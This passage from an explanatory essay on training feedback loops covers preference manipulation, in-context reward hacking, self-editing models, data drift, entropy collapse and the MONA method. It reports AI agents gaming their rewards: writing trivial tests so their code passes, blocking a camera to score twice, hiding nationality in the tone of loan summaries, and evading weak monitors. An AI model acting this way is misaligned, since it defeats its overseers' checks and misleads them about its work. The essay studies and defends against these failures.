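Learning a person's preferences first and then optimising for them can lock those preferences in. If a therapy chatbot learned a user's preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it would go on encouraging those patterns. Retraining it from time to time might not help, because the user, still under its influence, may repeat the same preferences. The new data would then seem to confirm what the chatbot had already learned, much as a regulator's data can seem to confirm a false model of the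 system it controls.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period does reveal some harms, such as a flattering answer that the user later regrets. But Carroll and colleagues prove that it can also create an incentive to influence the user's preferences. Suppose that a person's preferences can change only once and permanently, and that the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it. Then, if the system scores each moment by her preferences at that moment, a sufficiently long horizon makes it optimal to change her preferences. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target only if it doesn't come from preferences that the model produced.

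Williams and colleagues trained models over as many as ten exchanges and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so better methods might give a different result. Optimising one step at a time avoids some, but not all, of these incentives.

Feedback can also change what a system does without any update to the model's weights, if the results of its past outputs remain in its input. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, studied agents that could see the results of their earlier outputs and revise those outputs. Over successive rounds, a GPT-4 agent writing Twitter posts made them more engaging and also more toxic. In another experiment, agents found ways around errors, and the more errors they tried to get around, the more unsafe actions they took. Pan calls this *in-context reward hacking*.

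### Models that write their own training data

User feedback gives a model indirect influence over what it learns. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, made the influence direct. In their system, SEAL, a model writes a *self-edit*, which is a set of training examples for itself and sometimes also settings such as the learning rate. Training has two loops:

- In the inner loop, the model writes a self-edit about a new task or passage, and ordinary fine-tuning on that self-edit changes its weights.
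- In the outer loop, the updated model takes a test. If it does better, further training makes self-edits of that kind more probable.

In one experiment, the model had to absorb short passages and then answer questions about them without seeing the text. Zweiger and colleagues gave it two rounds of outer training, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage. They compared the results with other sources of training data, for single passages and for 200 passages at once:

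| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's own notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's 7-billion-parameter model wrote slightly more useful notes for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 did. In the other experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to transform the examples in a set of visual puzzles and how to train on them. Its self-edits led to the right answer 72.5% of the time after outer training, up from 20% before. This test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because a model of that size could solve them with the best settings. Settings designed by people reached 100%.

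SEAL's outer loop rewards the model for choosing data that improve its own later performance, so SEAL is not an incentive-free learner. Zweiger and colleagues point out that the full state of the problem has to include the model's weights, because the same self-edit may help one version of the model and not another. The weights therefore play the same role as the belief state in dual control. However, the reward measures performance after only one update, so a self-edit gets no credit for making later self-edits work better. The training step also treats the reward as fixed when it computes how to change the weights.

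A probing controller gets new evidence from the world, but SEAL's notes contain only what the passage and the model's existing knowledge already implied. A perfect Bayesian learner that had read the passage would gain nothing by rewriting it. The notes help because a model learns facts better from fine-tuning on restatements than on the raw text. The gain still comes through knowledge, but the notes make up for a defect in the learner instead of a lack of data.

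The martingale property does not protect against this, because it holds only for a learner that accounts for how it obtained its data. Fine-tuning does not account for this, so a model trained on its own false notes would move towards the falsehoods in them. Only the test in the outer loop penalises this shift, and it works because people supply the questions, which stay the same whatever the model writes.

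Zweiger and colleagues suggest removing that limit by having the model write its own test questions while the passage is in front of it, so that the method works on passages with no questions attached. The model could then earn reward either by writing better notes or by writing easier questions. A developer could reduce the risk of easier questions by having a separate model write them, or by checking progress on questions the model did not help write.

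*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) extends the idea to a newer model, Qwen3-8B. It defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to improve at a task, which could include collecting data or rewriting the software around the model. In its experiments, as in SEAL's, self-edits consist only of training data and training settings.

A system that kept doing this after release would be a *continual learner*. SEAL isn't one yet. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of self-edits, performance on earlier passages gradually declined, and each trial took 30 to 45 seconds. If such systems become practical, their data will come largely from whatever work they are doing, and nobody will have chosen those data with safety in mind. Tests before release will also reveal less about the system that people end up using. Storing what the system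 learns as readable text would let a developer inspect and delete it, which is much harder with changes to the weights.

### Outputs that return without an incentive

A model's outputs can enter later training sets even if nothing rewards it for putting them there. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when people post a model's outputs online and a developer later collects them along with human work. In each round, the developer adds *m* examples labeled by humans and *k* examples labeled by the latest model, then trains a new model on all the data.

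Suppose two-thirds of a set of photographs show nurses and the rest show doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always gives the most probable label will call them all nurses, which raises the share of nurse labels in the next training set. A model that picks labels at random in the same proportions as its training data will keep the share at two-thirds.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far the bias can grow. If each model's outputs are at most δ more biased than its training data, the bias never exceeds the original human level by more than:

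δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

Each new model adds δ to the bias of its data, and new human examples dilute that bias. The bias reaches its limit when these two effects balance. If a fifth of the new examples come from people, the total bias is at most 5δ, however many rounds follow.

They tested this on images and text. When half the training pictures showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, while models supplied 80% of the new labels. Labels shifted much more in a system that described who was doing what in photographs. In activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as women, so δ was already 0.2. The share rose to 97% after 16 rounds, and it reached 95% even when people supplied half the new labels. In activities with mostly men, the labels shifted towards men.

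For text, the outcome depended on how the model chose its words. When GPT-2, a small model, sampled from its probable words, the average number of quotation marks in a passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the single most probable passage, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. That exceeded the estimated limit, perhaps because the first model's error did not predict the errors of later models well.

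These experiments gave no reward for getting an output into the next training set, so steering can't have caused the drift, and removing the incentive to steer wouldn't change it. More human data helps, as do outputs that match the variety of the training data. Because drift can occur without an incentive to steer, it is hard to infer an incentive from drift alone. If a chatbot's later versions flatter more than its earlier ones, flattering conversations may simply have accumulated in the data. To separate the explanations, a developer could train one version with rewards and another on the same data without them.

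### Does a loss of variety amount to incomplete learning?

Variety also matters when a model learns from its own attempts at a task. In *on-policy* reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to a question, a checker or reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Researchers usually measure the variety of the model's choices by *entropy*, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one is almost certain. Entropy falls sharply in many training runs, which is called *entropy collapse*. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run with a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring.

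The mechanism looks like the incomplete learning of the shop that stops trying new prices. Suppose a model can attack a type of problem by method A, which works half the time, or method B, which works 70% of the time. If it chooses B with probability *q*, a basic training step changes the log-odds of choosing B, on average, in proportion to:

0.2 × *q*(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.5 this is 0.05, and at *q* = 0.01 it is 0.002, so learning is 25 times slower. If the model samples 16 answers to each question and *q* is 0.01, 85% of these groups will contain no attempt by method B, and the model can't learn from them that B is better. A few unlucky failures of B early in training could therefore leave the model using A for the rest of the run.

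But the average step still favours B as long as *q* is above zero. A model that samples might eventually return to method B, unlike the player stuck on the worse slot machine. Successful learning also produces low entropy when one answer is best. A collapse counts as incomplete learning only if it leaves the model with a worse answer that more exploration would have corrected.

Several results suggest, but don't prove, that this happens. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, attributes a halt in long-term accuracy gains to lost exploration, and *R^3* (2026) links early collapse to performance that levels off too soon. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with a more severe collapse are worse calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. This is consistent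 with a learner that has become sure of something it hasn't checked. But these findings are mostly associations, and a run can level off for other reasons, such as reaching the limit of what the model can do.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the collapse. *Revisiting Entropy* attributes it mainly to training that raises the probability of tokens in answers that scored better than expected. This agrees with the simple account in which successful answers crowd out alternatives. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instead attributes it to uncontrolled exploration over a vast number of possible tokens and long answers, and recommends exploring only where it is useful.

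The remedies are a better test because they change exploration directly. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, is the closest equivalent of adding random pushes to a regulator's input. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that this delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Training changes how varied a language model's output is, whereas an LQR controller can't reduce the noise an engineer sets.

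*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes runs in which rewarding entropy itself made entropy explode and training unstable. The model earns this reward, like the information reward in active inference, whether or not the result is useful. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) limits the size of its entropy bonus and lets it shrink as the model becomes more confident, so the bonus encourages exploration mainly at the start.

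The survey describes a more selective method that gives a bonus to final answers the model has rarely produced. This is close to Kumar and Becker's optimism, since it favours options with little evidence against them. The method reduced the collapse and improved accuracy. This is the best evidence for the comparison, because it suggests that the models had been missing better answers that they could find with the bonus. A more decisive experiment would take a model whose entropy had collapsed, make it try approaches it had stopped using, and check whether it kept using them after further training.

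## Training an agent to optimise one step at a time

A recommender that reshapes its users' tastes often gives up some engagement now to get more later. It learns to do this because training credits the early recommendation with the later engagement. A developer could prevent this by training the agent to maximise only its next reward, but then the agent wouldn't learn useful preparation either, such as backing up a file before editing it.

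Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way round this problem in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The agent receives the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that action will be later. The action's actual later consequences do not reinforce it.

MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if she understood it. A hack is multi-step if it takes at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have recorded. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, but MONA is meant for hacks that nobody would notice.

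### The two objectives side by side

Let *s* be the situation at a given step, *a* the action, *r* the reward and γ a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises:

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + expected value of { γ*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + … }

MONA favours the action that maximises:

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

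Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, which plays the role of the cost-to-go in the Bellman equation. Ordinary training estimates the cost-to-go from what happens later in the episode, but MONA replaces that estimate with the overseer's forecast.

The developer lets the agent complete whole episodes, cuts them into separate one-step episodes, adds an overseer's approval to each step's reward and runs an ordinary training update. The overseer can base her approval on the agent's explanation or on extensive research, but not on what the action actually caused.

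Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams described earlier to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval, so it can still gain by making an action look more useful than it is.

### Code that has to pass its own tests

In one experiment, an agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output. A fixed copy of the same model scored these tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote the code and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for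 evaluation, each with ten to twenty independent tests.

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, with the score for the tests serving as approval. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward for the code. That reward had ten times the weight of the test score, so the agent had a strong reason to write tests that were easy to pass.

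After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its code returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward but did worse on the independent tests.

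The ordinary agent gained by influencing its objective. Its first action determined which data would be used to score its second, much as a student might persuade her teacher to examine only one chapter.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. They believe this artificial step subtly affected what the model explored.

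### Blocking the camera

In the other experiment, an agent can directly manipulate an observation stream. The agent can push two boxes across a four-by-four grid into a hole in one corner. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in or after 50 moves. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other in unseen, and then push in the first as well.

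The agent always knows where everything is, so it learns nothing by blocking the camera. Blocking it changes the record that determines when scoring stops. If scoring stopped after the first box whether or not the camera saw it, blocking would only waste moves, so the agent's gain here also comes through the objective.

Farquhar and colleagues set the approval for each move to the reward the agent could still expect from its new position if it then did the task as intended. Suppose the intended route takes five moves and the camera route takes fifteen. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the camera route, because its total reward is 1.85, compared with 0.95 for the intended route. Under MONA, the first move on the intended route scores −0.01 plus an approval of 0.96, because four moves remain. If a move towards the camera leaves the agent six moves from finishing as intended, it scores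 −0.01 plus 0.94. The agent therefore takes the intended move, and the reward for the second box doesn't affect its choice.

The agents that optimised one step did not learn to block the camera, while those with long horizons did. The same contrast appeared when the researchers trained neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data they released:

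| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on a network that already blocked the camera every time when training began. The network unlearned the trick in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task, which shows that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't merely keep agents from discovering the hack.

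The researchers also varied the horizon and added random errors to the forecast. With larger errors, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. With no forecast, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, agents could look further ahead before they began to hack. A developer can't easily use this to choose a horizon, because she won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes.

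### A short horizon is different from certainty equivalence

A MONA agent without approval is close to a cautious controller with one decision left, since neither gives an action credit for anything that happens later. A certainty-equivalence controller ignores only what it will learn, so it can still plan many steps ahead, as the LQG regulator does, and benefit from its actions' later effects on the world.

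A two-day example shows the difference. An agent planning a bakery's production thinks there is a 60% chance that most regular customers prefer white bread and a 40% chance that they prefer brown. Tomorrow it has to choose which to bake, and the wrong choice costs 5 units. Unpredictable demand for speciality loaves will cost another 3. Today it can carry on as usual, survey the customers for 1 unit, or drop some specialities for 1 unit. The survey reveals which bread they prefer. Dropping specialities cuts the cost of unpredictable demand to 1.5. Ordinary sales today would reveal nothing useful.

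| Action today | Cost today | Total if white is certain | True expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Survey customers | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Drop some specialities | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that minimises only today's cost carries on as before. A certainty-equivalence planner treats white as certain, so it assigns no value to a survey. It still drops the specialities, because this makes demand steadier, a benefit that comes from changing the world rather than learning about it. A probing controller surveys the customers, which has the lowest true expected total cost.

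A cautious controller that planned over both days would also drop the specialities, because it would count the risk of baking the wrong bread but not the chance to remove that risk. How far a controller looks ahead and how it treats uncertainty are therefore separate choices. Optimising one step at a time removes an agent's incentive to experiment or to make its data easier to predict, provided that the benefits come after that step.

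The overseer's approval can then restore one incentive without the other. Suppose she forecasts that the survey will save 2 units, and gives no credit for dropping specialities because she wants the bakery to serve customers as they are. The agent values the survey at 2 − 1 = 1, carrying on at 0 and dropping specialities at −1, so it runs the survey. If she instead gave no credit for the survey but credited dropping specialities with the 1.5 units it would save, the agent would drop them. Under MONA, the overseer therefore decides which kinds of steering are acceptable.

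A classical controller that calculates only one step ahead has no plan beyond that step, but MONA limits only what training reinforces. The trained model may still reason about the distant future, just as a language model trained to predict one token at a time can write a coherent paragraph. Richard Ngo raised this objection to myopic training in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with aims from another source might pursue a multi-step hack, and say their method removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would create.

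### What the agent gives up

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it doesn't optimise the total. It also misses good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players at first but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

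The MONA paper also shows that the agent can do better than its overseer. If approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn after each action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every position. At each step, it chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. If approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn, the agent's own policy is optimal. Both results assume exact forecasts and perfect optimisation, so they show what good approval could achieve but not whether a human overseer would provide it.

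In the coding experiment, MONA produced code that did better on the independent tests, which were the measure that mattered. But the researchers designed their environments so that hacking would be rewarded. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much performance MONA loses on tasks with a sound reward, where a longer horizon would help the agent do what the designer wants. The researchers also built an auction game in which two agents could collude over a series of sales, but ordinary training did not produce stable collusion, so the game could not test whether MONA prevents it.

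Lengthening an agent's horizon does not reliably recover lost performance. In one small artificial decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it gives up the better path for a reward that arrives sooner.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

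### How approval can bring the incentive back

MONA's protection depends on where the overseer's forecast comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, the safest of which is for her to approve an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. She can allow more actions by judging whether each would help the agent finish the task, provided she does not watch what the agent then does. At the other extreme, she lets the episode run and reports the sum of the rewards as her approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

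The MONA experiments included an intermediate case with loan applications. An agent summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In this invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the agent to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, while MONA brought it close to the best score possible without using nationality.

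The researchers then changed how they calculated approval. They gave each summary to a fixed model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as approval for the summary. The MONA agent now learned to convey nationality through tone too, because it could influence the fixed model's decisions even though it could not coordinate with its own later ones. Counterfactual rewards avoid this problem because they depend on what would have happened under a default policy, whereas this approval depended on the agent's actual summary.

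A more capable forecaster can cause the same problem without seeing any outcome. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. She would then approve a hack she didn't understand.

Even when a human overseer judges each action, the agent can still look for single actions that she overrates. In the discussion of the blog post that accompanied *MONA*, a reader worried that an agent using a computer would learn actions that impressed its judges but accomplished nothing. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, replied that he expected some inefficiency, but not a useless agent. If the overseer wrongly approved a click on a restaurant's menu, for instance, she could approve going back at the next step. He also suggested letting her see the immediate result of each action. This reply is convincing for ordinary mistakes, but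 less so for an agent that is much better at persuading the overseer than she is at judging its actions.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and that it can't do unacceptable harm on its own. MONA would still need another safeguard against single-step hacks. In the coding task, for example, the agent could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, although the length penalty discouraged this.

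In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimise a model's written instructions instead of its weights, so that people can read the strategies it learns. The optimised instructions described reward hacks in plain language, and deleting those descriptions improved the model's behaviour while preserving its legitimate gains. The method leaves the incentive to hack the reward in place but makes its effects easier to find, so it could complement MONA.

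Further evidence on MONA is limited. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists it as a remedy for deception by AI agents. Heath repackaged the camera experiment and replaced the exact forecast with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour. His best agent with these classifiers never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

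This does not yet show that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to hack it. He notes that longer training might either make the agent competent or bring back the hacking.

### Selection between training runs

Developers usually compare several versions of an agent before release, keeping some and changing the training of others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, treats this as a selection pressure separate from the training reward. Selection based on held-out tests can favour behaviour that training discourages, or remove behaviour that training encourages.

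Such selection could undo MONA in the same way that population-based training revealed an incentive that gradient descent had left hidden. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents on the camera task with MONA, and each has a 5% chance of becoming a camera blocker by accident. The chance of getting at least one blocker is then 64%. If she keeps the agent with the highest total reward, she will keep a blocker whenever there is one, because a blocker earns about 1.85 and the honest agents earn 0.95. Context swapping would weaken this effect, since a different agent would collect the second box.

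A developer could also bring the hack back by tuning the agent's horizon to increase measured reward. In the camera experiment, longer horizons produced more hacking and therefore more measured reward, so she would tend to lengthen the horizon until the agent blocked the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues did not test selection between runs. They argue that hacks an agent finds by accident are much less dangerous than hacks it finds by optimising for them, because harmful strategies that look good are hard to find by chance. That argument is weaker when a developer trains many agents and keeps the highest scorer, because selecting by score favours agents that happened to find a hack. The developer can avoid this by selecting on a measure that the hack doesn't improve, such as the independent tests in the coding experiment, but MONA was attractive because it seemed to work without such a measure.
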